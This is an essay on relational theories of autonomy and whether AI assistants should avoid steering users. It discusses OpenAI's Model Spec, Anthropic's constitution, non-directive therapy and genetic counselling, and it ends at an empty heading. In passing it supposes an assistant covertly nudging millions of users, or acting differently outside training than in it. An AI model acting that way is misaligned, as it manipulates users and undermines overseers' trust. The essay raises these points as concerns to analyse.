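# Relational autonomy and the ideal of an AI that does not steer

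## What non-steering means and why it is asked of AI assistants

Personal autonomy means governing oneself, or acting on motives, values and ends that are one's own. An end is something a person wants or values for its own sake, as a nurse might value caring for patients. Philosophers disagree about what makes an end a person's own. Since the 1980s a number of them, mostly feminists, have developed relational theories of autonomy. On these theories, a person's relationships help to produce autonomy, are part of what autonomy is, or both.

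These theories bear on how AI assistants should advise people. Hundreds of millions of people talk to assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and some of them talk about what to do with their lives. The companies that train these assistants publish documents on how they want them to behave, and OpenAI's has included some rule against pushing users towards particular views since its first draft. To steer someone is to influence them, openly or covertly, towards an end or view that the influencer favours. Non-steering is the ideal that an adviser's own preferences should not affect the direction of a person's ends. The ideal seems to follow from respect for autonomy, but what that respect requires is less clear if people come to their ends through one another, because an adviser who helps someone govern herself will then probably influence what she ends up wanting.

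The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom is the ability to act, without constraints and perhaps with enough resources, while autonomy concerns the desires that move a person to act. A prisoner can have desires that are wholly her own and be unable to act on them, while someone who is free to do anything may be acting on desires that another person planted. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which few people if any reach. Most adults have basic autonomy, and it is a barrier to paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's will for that person's own good. An adviser can fully respect someone's basic autonomy and still leave them further from ideal autonomy, or nearer to it.

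### Four demands on an adviser

People who say that an assistant should not steer may have any of four demands in mind.

- No interference: the adviser does not coerce, deceive or obstruct the person.
- No manipulation: the adviser does not go round the person's judgement, for instance by playing on a fear or by picking which truths to mention.
- No agenda: the adviser is not trying to bring the person to an end or view that the adviser favours.
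- No effect: the person comes out of the conversation heading where she would have headed without it.

Suppose a teacher is thinking of leaving her job to train as a carpenter. A friend tells her she should go, and explains why. The friend has an agenda but has neither interfered with her choice nor manipulated her. A colleague who wants her to stay tells her three true stories about carpenters with ruined backs and doesn't mention the contented ones. He has manipulated her without lying or preventing her from leaving. A flatterer with no agenda praises whichever plan she mentioned last, which affects her confidence but doesn't help her judge the plan. Finally, a stranger answers her question about the training by telling her that it takes three years and pays very little, and she drops the plan. The stranger did nothing wrong by anyone's standard, but affected her decision more than all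 the others.

Strict non-steering requires more than having no agenda but less than having no effect. An adviser meets this standard if the person would have arrived at the same ends even if the adviser had preferred something else. A stranger who tells someone that a training course takes three years passes, because the length of the course doesn't depend on the stranger's preferences. An adviser who sincerely tries to be impartial fails if her own love of security influences which questions she asks, even though she has no agenda.

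Some philosophers think that something close to the first demand is enough for autonomy. On this non-interference standard, a person is autonomous so long as nobody coerces, deceives or obstructs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that Uma Narayan has defended an even weaker standard, on which a choice is autonomous if a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment makes it and nobody literally coerces her. Narayan wanted to limit the state's licence to interfere in people's voluntary choices, and a low bar is attractive for that purpose. But an adviser could meet it and still influence a person's choices a great deal.

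### The Deferential Wife

The standard test of the low bar is the Deferential Wife, a character in the philosopher Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and self-respect* (2012, first published in 1973). She dresses to her husband's taste, entertains the people he wants to see, and moves to another city because he will have a better job there. He does not give way on other things in return. She seldom forms interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She readily agrees that women are the equals of men in mind and body, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She is proud of doing this well, gets much of her happiness from it, and denies that anyone is violating her rights.

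Hill asked whether servility can be a vice, as arrogance is, and whether outsiders have any right to complain when a person sacrifices only her own interests. Later writers used the wife in his example to ask a different question, whether she governs herself. Many people feel that she does not, or not fully, but it has proved very hard to say why.

Michael Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* first rules out the easy explanations by assuming that the husband makes no threats, that divorce would not ruin his wife, and that deference is not just her best option among bad ones. Garnett concedes that these assumptions are unrealistic, since many women enter unequal relationships because social norms have left them little better to choose from. But a woman who grudgingly accepts such a role has an external problem, like the victim of a mugger. The puzzle is about the woman who would choose deference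 anyway, whose autonomy we have no reason to doubt if autonomy is only non-interference.

Examining the wife's psychology does not obviously help, and Garnett presents the problem as a dilemma. If self-government means government by a person's real self, the wife may well be governing herself, because her deference may be part of her real self. She may have reflected on it, approve of it, and have acquired it through the same kind of upbringing that gives everyone their basic values. If autonomy instead depends on having the right values, regardless of whose they are, the wife is not autonomous, but it is no longer clear that the theory is about self-government. Tracking what is truly valuable and governing oneself are both good, but someone needs to explain why they are the same good.

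Theorists have therefore split between content-neutral and substantive accounts of autonomy. On a content-neutral account, a person can hold any end autonomously if she forms or holds it in the right way. On Harry Frankfurt's influential content-neutral view, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly, and Andrea Westlund has observed that the wife seems to have no doubts about her role. On a substantive account, values are part of autonomy itself. Natalie Stoljar holds that the wife is not autonomous because she is motivated by false norms that tie a woman's worth to pleasing men. Susan Babbitt goes further and argues that habitual servility has left the wife without the kind of self to which the concept of autonomy applies.

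Defenders of content-neutral accounts, including Marilyn Friedman and John Christman, object that such verdicts disrespect the women concerned. Christman writes of silencing the voice of someone who has thought her position through. Andréa Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, replies that none of the explanations offered shows why a substantive theory would disrespect anyone. Nobody considers a moral theory disrespectful for implying that some people who believe themselves good are not, and it is unclear why a theory of autonomy should be different. Daventry seems right that respect cannot settle the definition of autonomy. The objection is still useful as a warning about conduct, because an adviser who decides that a woman's stated wishes are not really hers has a reason to stop listening to them.

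Garnett resolves the case by locating the problem in the relation between the two people. On this account, deference is a disposition to treat someone else's desires as weighty reasons for action whatever their content, and a person with this disposition is under another's rule even if she welcomes it. Her choice of such a life may be fully autonomous, but the life itself has less autonomy in it, which explains why people have conflicting intuitions about the case. The account also implies that good behaviour by the adviser is not enough, because she can be under her husband's rule even if he does not interfere, manipulate or have an agenda. If he remarks that he has always liked the coast, with no thought of moving her there, she will start packing. A user who deferred to an AI assistant in this way would treat its stray remarks as directions too, and the assistant's lack of an agenda would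 do little to protect her.

There is also no obviously neutral way to advise her. If she asks an assistant to help plan the move, it could discuss only removal firms and school places, but that would go along with her habit of leaving her own wishes out. Asking what she would miss about the old city would invite her to form a preference that she does not have and, in her own view, does not need.

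### OpenAI's rule, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The company has reworded the rule on influence more than once, and not all versions require the same thing.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the first draft of the Spec, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default behaviour. Under this default, the assistant should inform people, not influence them, and make them feel heard. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that the Earth is flat, and the assistant mentions that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. When the user repeats the claim, the ideal reply is that everyone may believe what they like and that the assistant is not there to persuade. OpenAI considered it worse to reply that the claim is a misconception at odds with well-established evidence.

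This comes close to requiring that the assistant have no effect on people, even on a question of fact. The principle is also unstable, because good information influences the people who receive it. OpenAI seems to have recognized the difficulty. It requested feedback on this principle in particular and asked what responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

In February 2025 OpenAI changed its wording. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", it said models should help users make their own best decisions, partly by not steering them with an agenda. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) states that the assistant must never try to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly. Steering could include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, or refusing to engage with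 controversial topics. OpenAI's reason is that forming one's own opinions is part of a person's autonomy and sense of who they are. The assistant should therefore support the user's explorations without trying to influence or constrain the conclusions.

That short passage contains three of the four demands. The headline forbids an agenda, the examples are mostly kinds of manipulation, and the closing words, about not trying to influence conclusions, move back towards demanding that the assistant have no effect. Elsewhere in the same version, however, OpenAI plainly wants the assistant to have an effect. It asks for a "firm sounding board" that may disagree with users and challenge their thinking, and it warns against sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. On most moral questions the assistant should give context and take no side, but it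 should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI also counts refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda, because silence implicitly endorses the status quo. This is an important concession that withholding influence in one form can amount to exerting it in another.

In one example from the 2025 text, a user who is no longer sure of her feelings asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only she can decide and suggests she think back to when things began to change. In another example, a user feels like giving up on friends altogether. The assistant gently warns that talking to nobody may leave the person lonelier, and suggests telling the friends how it feels or finding someone else to trust. The assistant favours friendship in the second case but no particular outcome for the romance in the first. Even so, its advice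 about the boyfriend has a slant, because asking when things began to change directs the user to look for a decline rather than, for example, what she still enjoys with him.

The preference for friendship is deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update added a section called "Respect real-world ties", meant to support people's connection to the wider world and discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI gave the section root-level authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. The updated document therefore contains both a firm rule in favour of at least one human good and a rule against agendas. These are consistent only if the rule against agendas concerns contested or private ends and leaves room for ends that nearly everyone shares.

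The words "of its own" also limit the requirement. Outside its own consumer products, OpenAI lets developers who build on its models set a point of view for the assistant. In one example, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. The user is then talking to something with an agenda, even though the agenda is not the assistant's own. Whether companies' control over an assistant disqualifies it as a partner is a separate question.

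The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also added defaults on supporting human agency. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The emphasis on agency still matters here, because strengthening someone's ability to choose affects her, and it is not obvious that anyone can affect her powers without also affecting her ends.

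### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. *Claude's new constitution*, published on 22 January 2026, describes it as a detailed account of Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behaviour, and of the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and explains its reasons at length. The company also warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

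Under the constitution, Claude should respect users' autonomy, care about their wellbeing, and aim to be a positive presence in their lives. It may give frank opinions, and reliance on it is acceptable if the user would accept that reliance on reflection. This differs from starting with a rule against changing minds. Nobody can be a positive presence in someone's life without affecting them. Giving a frank opinion is also an open attempt to influence what someone thinks, so a strict rule of non-steering would exclude many frank opinions.

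This approach makes an assistant more useful, but it also requires judgement calls. Autonomy and wellbeing favour the same response in most conversations, but in some they conflict, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. Even together, the two may settle little, as the case of the Deferential Wife shows. She says she is happy and endorses the life she leads, so an assistant that relied on her own description of her wellbeing and on her stated choices would find nothing amiss.

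### The case for restraint

People accept that their friends have agendas. Friends want one another's marriages to succeed and despair over one another's jobs, and most people would think less of a friend who never had such feelings. A defender of non-steering has to explain why an AI assistant should be held to a stricter standard, and there are good reasons for one.

The most distinctive reason for asking AI assistants not to steer is their scale. A friend's bias affects a few people, who have other friends with other biases, whereas an assistant's bias runs the same way through a vast number of conversations at once. A society can absorb many differing influences far more safely than a single influence repeated across millions of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 million people use a system and that a slight bias in its replies moves one in a thousand towards city life, religion,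 or having children later. That would shift 300,000 people in the same direction, and none of them would have noticed anything odd.

The argument is strong, but it supports reticence only in part, because reticence is also a policy that a provider applies everywhere. If an assistant always lays out both sides of a moral question and stops, over enough conversations it might teach people that such questions have no better or worse answers. That influence would also be uniform, even if nobody meant it. Scale makes any systematic lean a concern, intended or not, but a deliberate one is more concerning because a system that pursues an aim can adapt its methods to each user until something works.

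The assistant's values may also be wrong. OpenAI admits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An assistant allowed to guide people towards good lives would guide them by whatever values its training had produced. The same faulty training has to instil the rule against steering, so the rule could fail in the same way. But outsiders can check transcripts for steering with some hope of agreement, whereas to check whether the assistant steered people towards the right ends, they would first have to agree on what those ends are.

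Users also cannot inspect an assistant's motives. People judge a friend's advice by what they know about her, such as what she stands to gain, how her past advice turned out, and whether she has always disliked the partner in question. But the user of an assistant sees only the conversation. As OpenAI explains in the 2025 Spec, users may be unaware of instructions from the developer, whose goals may differ from theirs, and the company does not show them the model's hidden reasoning, except perhaps in summary. OpenAI promises to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the product that does the user no good. The promise is welcome, but users have to take it on trust. It makes some sense to forbid both good and self-interested guidance when people cannot tell them apart.

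Another reason is that people disagree about the good life. OpenAI argues that there is often no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. For that project the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and made some changes where they did not. Such broad agreement is reassuring about the rules, but it gives nobody authority over the goals of a user whose faith or way of life puts her in the minority.

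The case for non-steering depends largely on what one takes an AI assistant to resemble. If it is like a state or a broadcaster, a single institution addressing a whole population, then a thin standard such as Narayan's has real appeal, as does reserve about how people should live. In a friend or counsellor, that reserve can be a failure of care. An AI assistant resembles both, because its provider deals with the public much as an institution does, while each user consults it alone about her own life.

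These reasons make a good case against manipulation and a serious one against agendas. They do not show that an adviser could have no effect, and the relational theories suggest that nobody should want such an adviser. The philosopher Annette Baier called persons "second persons", heirs to the people who formed and cared for them. Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones enable people to be autonomous, rather than isolation. On that view, the teacher who wants to be a carpenter and the Deferential Wife both got their wishes from somewhere, so the difference between them cannot be that other people influenced only one of them. If people always form their ends among other people, a good partner has to be judged by something other than the absence of influence.

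## What happened when counsellors tried not to steer

Psychotherapists and genetic counsellors were trying not to steer people decades before anyone wrote a rule against steering for AI assistants. Researchers have recorded sessions in both professions, and the recordings give some evidence of how closely the counsellors kept to the ideal.

### Rogers's non-directive therapy

The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed non-directive therapy, also called client-centred therapy, in the 1940s. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946), he wrote that the therapist leaves responsibility for the client's life with the client and makes the atmosphere warm enough for him to voice any attitude, however absurd or contradictory. The therapist sets limits on behaviour but not on feelings, so a child may feel like breaking a window but may not break it. The therapist mostly listens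 and reflects the client's feelings back to show that he has understood them. He accepts those feelings without approving or disapproving of them.

A Rogerian therapist avoids questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. If a client says that she ought to visit her mother but keeps finding excuses, he might reply that she feels she should go and that part of her doesn't want to. He would not ask what her mother had done, propose a short visit, or tell her that most people feel this way about their parents. Even that last remark, though kind, would replace her judgement of her feelings with his.

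Rogers's reason was his belief, which he called a discovery, that most people, if not all, have a drive towards growth strong enough for therapy to rely on it entirely. He thought clients know which subjects they are ready to explore, will stop before they panic, and can reach truer insights than a therapist could give them. In his view, other schools only paid lip service to this capacity. He compared their confidence in the client to that of a mother who believes her adolescent can run his own life, provided he takes the directions she approves of.

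Rogers thought that a client's capacities emerge only in the right relationship with the therapist. The therapist is therefore supposed to have a large effect on the client, but must not choose the direction of that effect.

Trainees found this hard. Rogers quoted a young minister who had spent several months learning the method. The minister's clients kept asking him for a hint about what to do next, and he wondered whether it was right to leave a person helpless when he might show them the way out. He concluded that the method was useless unless the counsellor really believed that people could work things out for themselves.

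Rogers also claimed that the course of therapy was predictable. Clients would voice deep feelings, accept attitudes they had denied, and then choose new goals for themselves. Their new behaviour would be more mature and more in harmony with the needs of others. He was so sure of this pattern that he could play students a first interview and promise them what the later ones would contain. It is surprising that clients would all head the same way if nobody was directing them. Rogers explained this by growth forces inside the clients, but a sceptic could reply that the therapist was supplying the direction without noticing.

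### Truax's analysis of Rogers's sessions

Laboratory work gave the sceptics some support. In the 1950s Joel Greenspoon asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "mm-hmm" after every plural noun, and they began to say more of them. As Eelen recounts in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, people immediately used such experiments to argue that Rogers's therapy was directive too. Eelen considers the early studies somewhat naive, because they treated a murmur as a reward regardless of who gave it, to whom and in what setting. Finding out whether a therapist's warmth works in the same way requires studying real therapy.

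Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, took up that question in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966). Rogers's acceptance should have followed every kind of client speech equally if it was unconditional. If it was working as a reward, it should have followed some kinds more than others, and those kinds should have become more common as therapy went on.

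Truax used excerpts from recordings of one of Rogers's long, successful cases. Clinical psychologists rated the client's statements on nine characteristics, including insight, ambiguity, anxiety, emotional release, and how far she was working on her problems. They also rated how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was. Truax then checked whether the ratings of Rogers varied with the ratings of the client.

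Rogers's responses varied with five of the nine characteristics. He tended to respond more favourably when the client showed insight, drew finer distinctions about herself and her feelings, spoke unambiguously, focused on her problems, or expressed herself in a style like his own. His responses did not vary with her anxiety, blocking, emotional release, or whether her feelings were positive or negative. Truax predicted that the client's speech would change over time on the characteristics Rogers had favoured and stay the same on the others. The prediction held for seven of the nine.

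The study doesn't prove that even Rogers steered, though it is widely cited as proof. It covers one client and one therapist, and Truax chose a therapy that had gone well. Clients in successful therapy would probably gain insight whether or not anyone rewarded them for it. It is also easier to show empathy for a clear statement than for a muddled one, so some of the selectivity may only reflect how well Rogers understood the client. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to vary the therapist's warmth deliberately and see whether the client's speech changed with it.

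The kind of influence also matters. Most of what Rogers seems to have favoured concerns how a person thinks about her life, and a client could become clearer and more insightful whether she decided to leave her husband or stay with him. The resemblance in style is harder to excuse, because self-government doesn't require a client to talk like Rogers.

A much larger study looks at the other half of the exchange, how clients respond to therapists. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,573 transcribed sessions with 37 clients. They scored each turn with a language model and checked samples of the scores against human ratings. After a therapist was more empathic, the client disclosed slightly more in the next turn and expressed more sadness, anxiety and similar feelings. The associations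 were small but consistent, with standardised coefficients of about 0.09 for disclosure and 0.12 for the negative feelings. The researchers did not know which schools of therapy the therapists belonged to, and a therapist may become more empathic because a client is already opening up. Still, the result is what one would expect if warmth draws out some kinds of speech more than others.

Rogers seems to have known that a therapist's remarks affect what clients say. In a later essay on empathy, he recalled that recordings had let his team identify which remarks deepened a client's self-exploration and which stopped it. By 1946 he was already criticizing cases he and his colleagues had published for their "vestiges of subtle directiveness".

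### Genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors explain to people what a hereditary condition would mean for them or their children, how likely it is, and which tests exist. Many of their clients are deciding whether to have a child or continue a pregnancy. According to *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, the field adopted non-directiveness in America in the late 1960s and in other countries during the 1980s. The aim was to promote clients' autonomy, which people then understood mainly as non-interference, and to move away from paternalistic medicine.

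Genetic counsellors also had a stronger reason than most advisers to keep their own preferences out of their counselling, because their field had a eugenic past to repudiate. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenicists in Europe and the United States tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, in some places by compulsory sterilisation. A counsellor who nudged each couple towards avoiding a disabled child would be pursuing a similar end.

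In *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling* (1997), Susan Michie and colleagues used transcripts of 131 consultations to test whether genetic counsellors avoided steering their patients. The researchers counted statements in which counsellors gave advice, evaluated something, or reinforced what the patient had said or done. The average consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations and 1.7 reinforcing statements. Julia Hinde, who covered the study for *Times Higher Education*, reported that half of the patients who faced a decision felt steered by their counsellor. Counsellors were most likely to offer solutions to patients of low socio-economic status.

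Counting advice is a crude way to measure steering. A counsellor who tells a man to let his sister know that she may be a carrier has given advice, but has not influenced his decision about having children. The patients' own reports are better evidence, although some people may feel steered by an unwelcome fact and others may be steered without noticing. The difference by social status is the most worrying result. Counsellors may have underestimated poorer patients, or those patients may have asked for more guidance, and the figures do not separate the two. In either case, an officially neutral service treated people differently according to their status.

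Some of the influence comes from the system in which the counsellor works. Angus Clarke, a British clinical geneticist, argued in *Is Non-directive Genetic Counselling Possible?* (1991) that offering prenatal diagnosis amounts to recommending it, and tacitly to recommending termination if the result is bad. The people who run a health service do not usually offer tests they think patients should refuse. On this argument, even a counsellor who had no opinions and put no pressure on patients would be part of a system that favours testing and, after a bad result, termination.

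Other pressures arise in the conversation itself. Suppose two parents both carry a variant that causes cystic fibrosis. The counsellor can tell them that each child has a one in four chance of having the disease, or a three in four chance of not having it. The two statements are equivalent, but people often respond to them differently, and she has to say one first. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* lists such framing effects and the unequal standing of practitioner and client among the reasons to doubt that counsellors can be non-directive in practice. Midwives and obstetricians have also reported slipping into directing patients, partly because patients ask them to.

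### Kessler's and White's revisions

Some writers concluded that the profession had defined its ideal badly. Seymour Kessler, a psychologist who trained genetic counsellors, complained in *Nondirectiveness Revisited* (1997) that people defined non-directiveness by what a counsellor should not do. He redefined it as active procedures that promote clients' autonomy and ability to direct themselves. He thought a good session should raise clients' self-esteem and give them more control over their lives and decisions. Kessler treated directiveness as a kind of coercive persuasion, so a counsellor could be forthcoming, and even influential, without being directive.

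Kessler's definition changes what Michie's figures mean, because six pieces of advice in an hour would not break the rule if they left the client better able to decide. But almost any adviser can believe that her own advice does this. Researchers can count statements in a transcript, but to check Kessler's version they would have to find out whether clients had become better at deciding, which is much harder.

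The bioethicist Mary White went further in *Decision-Making Through Dialogue* (1998), proposing that counsellors should take responsibility for whether a client has thought her decision through. Under her proposal, counsellors may volunteer information the client did not ask for and challenge choices they find questionable, but they may not prescribe an answer. In a companion paper, *"Respect for Autonomy" in Genetic Counseling*, White distinguished autonomy as a negative right, which protects the client's decision from interference, from autonomy as a positive right, which entitles her to the best decision-making process a counsellor can help her have. White counted a decision as good when the client's values and goals, once she has worked them out, are in equilibrium.

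A pregnant woman might say she will have an amniocentesis "just to know", and then ask what the counsellor would do. A strict Rogerian would reflect her uncertainty back to her, whereas Kessler's counsellor might ask how she has made hard decisions before and what helped. On White's approach, the counsellor could also point out that the procedure carries a small risk of miscarriage and ask whether the result would change anything. The woman may well then decide against the test. If she does, the counsellor has changed her decision by getting her to think about it, which White wants counsellors to be able to do.

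White's distinction between challenging and prescribing is less clear than it seems, though. A counsellor challenges the choices that she herself finds questionable. If she questions women who decline tests more often than women who accept them, she will move her clients towards testing without recommending it. To avoid this, she would need to put equally hard questions to the clients she agrees with, which few people do naturally.

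The norm has survived all this in a softened form. It remains in the guidelines of several professional societies, and Switzerland has written it into law. It has no agreed definition. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness* quotes a typical one from Clarke, in which the counsellor aims not to guide the patient to a predetermined outcome and supports her in reaching her own decision. Because this definition concerns aims, it would allow the counsellor a good deal of influence. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* recounts that when researchers asked Polish clinical geneticists to define the principle, 31 did. Of these, 21 mentioned giving full and true information, and 21 mentioned having no impact on the patient's decision, which they typically explained as not imposing one's own opinion. Taken literally, these two requirements conflict, because full information often affects the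 decision. Some critics want to go further than redefining the principle. *Re-examining the Ethics of Genetic Counselling in the Genomic Era* (2020) argues for placing less emphasis on autonomy, so that counsellors can offer clear guidance about obtaining and using genetic information.

### Whether an unattainable ideal is worth keeping

Within Rogers's own tradition, *A critique of nondirectivity in the person-centered approach* (Kahn, 1999) argued that no therapist can be consistently non-directive, because personal and theoretical biases are unavoidable. If that is right, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, it seems advisers cannot have a duty not to steer.

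How far this argument succeeds depends on what non-steering means. It defeats the demand that an adviser have no effect. It also seriously weakens the ideal that an adviser's preferences should make no difference to where the person ends up, since unnoticed biases will affect which remarks the adviser responds to warmly. But it does not refute the demand that an adviser pursue no agenda, because people can usually refrain from trying to bring about an outcome even when they cannot be sure they have no influence on it.

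Many person-centred therapists say this was all they ever meant. *What it really means to be non directive* (2024), in the journal of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, quotes the therapists Moon and Rice, who accept that any two people in a relationship will influence each other. They say the non-directive therapist intends to refrain from "exerting influence in the service of any therapist agenda". Wilkins observes that most of the controversy since the 1940s has been about what "non-directive" means.

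An ideal can also restrain people who never fully meet it. No judge is entirely free of prejudice, but judges who try to be impartial, and whom others criticise when they are not, are probably fairer than judges who have given up trying. Rogers and his colleagues compared their recordings with the ideal, found directive habits in their own work, and dropped them. Similarly, the extra guidance that poorer patients received in Michie's study looks like a failing largely because the profession had promised not to steer anyone. If the profession had expected its members to give guidance, the same figures might have passed for good service.

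The ideal has drawbacks that this reply tends to leave out. Counsellors who believe they are neutral have less reason to look for their own influence, and clients who believe their counsellor is neutral have less reason to resist that influence. An adviser can also reduce her influence by being less useful, for example by refusing to tell a frightened couple what others in their position have found helpful. Her good intentions also do not determine how a client hears her. The psychologist Gillian Proctor, whom the British journal also quotes, thinks the intention to refrain from influence radically changes the balance of power in therapy. But she warns therapists not to ignore a client's own history with power, which affects how much authority the client sees in them. The Deferential Wife, for example, might take a therapist's reflection as an instruction.

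The record supports fairly well the claim that advisers cannot avoid influencing people, though Truax's single case provides less of that support than its fame suggests. The record does not establish that some influence is good for people. Judges cannot entirely avoid prejudice either, but that does not mean a little prejudice improves a verdict. If all influence damaged autonomy and nobody could avoid it, everyone's autonomy would be somewhat damaged, and the right policy would be to keep influence as low as possible.

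Showing that some influence is good requires an argument about what autonomy is or what advisers owe people. White argues that respecting a client's autonomy requires more than leaving her to decide on partial information or poor reasoning. Yarborough and colleagues had argued in *The role of beneficence in clinical genetics* (1989) that respecting autonomy involves more than respecting choices, and that counsellors also have a duty to do good. They concluded that counsellors should sometimes try to persuade their clients. These moral arguments would be just as strong if perfectly neutral counselling were possible. On White's view, a neutral counsellor would still fail a client by letting her make a muddled decision that the counsellor could easily have helped to clear up. Whether White is right depends on whether one person can improve another's capacity to choose, and on how that happens.

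## How other people help build the capacity to choose

White wanted counsellors to leave their clients better able to decide. That is possible only if one person can give another some of that ability, and relational theorists think everyone who has it got it from other people. Kant urged his readers to use their own understanding "without direction from another", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, but a reader able to take his advice had already had years of direction from people who taught her to read, to give reasons, and to put her feelings into words.

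Baier argues more generally in *Cartesian persons* (1981) that people are "second persons", since each of them learned how to be a person from somebody who already was one. Philosophers have often left this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999), the theories that dominate modern Western thought seem to leave out childhood and start with a self that already has some basic desires and the power to reason. Thomas Hobbes even imagined men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, though only as a device for his argument.

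The legal theorist Nedelsky describes autonomy as the capacity to find one's own law, and argues that other people must nurture this capacity, though they can also threaten it. The philosopher Charles Taylor makes a similar claim about identity. He argues that people work out who they are in dialogue with those who matter to them, and sometimes in a struggle against what those people want them to be. This dialogue continues in adult life, and a person may go on arguing with a parent who has died.

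Nedelsky is mainly concerned with how people become able to choose, and Taylor with what they choose to be. An adviser could accept everything Nedelsky says about capacities and still try to avoid influencing people's ends. If Taylor is right, that is harder, because people never finish forming their ends and form them partly in conversation.

### Compatibility, cause and constitution

How much other people's role in building the capacity to choose matters for non-steering depends on what one concludes from it. The most modest conclusion is that people can be autonomous while depending on others. *The Autonomous-Relational Self* supports this by separating two scales that people often confuse. Agency runs from autonomy to rule by others, and distance runs from separateness to closeness. A man who lives alone may still arrange his life as his dead mother would have liked, while a woman who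 rings her sister every evening may make up her own mind. Taking advice is therefore not in itself a loss of self-government. But this is no reason to drop a rule against steering, because people could depend on an adviser who never steered them.

A stronger claim is that relationships help to produce and sustain autonomy. Autonomy might survive close relationships without being caused by them, so this claim needs evidence about how people develop. Psychologists have compared parents who support a child's autonomy, for instance by giving reasons and taking the child's point of view seriously, with parents who control the child through pressure or guilt. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) describe a dispute among researchers over whether the benefits of support and the harms of control are universal, or whether personality and culture can reduce them or even cancel them out. Soenens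 and colleagues take a middle position, that children differ in what they experience as controlling and in how they cope with it.

The same is probably true of adults. Being asked "What do you want?" may relieve one person and feel like a reproach to another. It is also less certain than it looks which is cause and which is effect, since parents have less reason to control a child who already manages her own affairs. Still, people learn almost everything else with help, so it would be very surprising if they learned to reason about their lives without any.

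If relationships cause autonomy, non-interference is too low a standard for a good adviser. A person may have trouble choosing because nobody ever helped her learn how, and leaving her alone won't fix that. But to conclude that an adviser should influence her ends, one would have to add that nobody can strengthen her capacity to choose without affecting what she chooses, or can do so only by being much less useful. Relationships can also stunt autonomy, so the causal claim gives as much reason to avoid some kinds of influence as to use others.

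The strongest claim is that relationships are part of what autonomy is. This is true on a constitutively relational theory, whereas on a causally relational theory relationships only help people develop and keep their autonomy. Suppose two women have exactly the same skills, memories and attitudes, but the people around them treat them very differently. A causal theorist would say that they are equally autonomous for now, though one of them may later lose her autonomy. A constitutive theorist could say that only one of them is autonomous. Marina Oshana, for example, counts real power over one's own life as part of autonomy, so on her view a slave is not autonomous, whatever his state of mind.

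More evidence about how upbringing affects autonomy can support a causal claim, but it cannot establish the constitutive claim that relationships are part of what autonomy is. Marilyn Friedman draws this distinction in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). Nedelsky calls autonomy a way of interacting with others, but she also describes it in terms that sound individualistic, such as people's ability to shape their own lives. Friedman points out that both can be true, because the individualistic description describes what autonomy is, while the relationships explain how people come to have it.

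A stronger claim needs a premise about the concept of autonomy, and Paul Benson offers one in Veltman and Piper's collection. He argues that an autonomous person regards herself as able to answer for what she does, and that this makes sense only among people who could question her. If Benson is right, an adviser who never challenges a person may be withholding part of what autonomy consists in, at least if she has nobody else to challenge her. That would be a serious objection to the reply in OpenAI's first draft that tells the flat-earther everyone may believe what they like. But Benson's premise doesn't make any particular adviser part of a person's autonomy, and it doesn't justify anyone in pushing her towards the ends they favour.

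### Whether some ends are off limits

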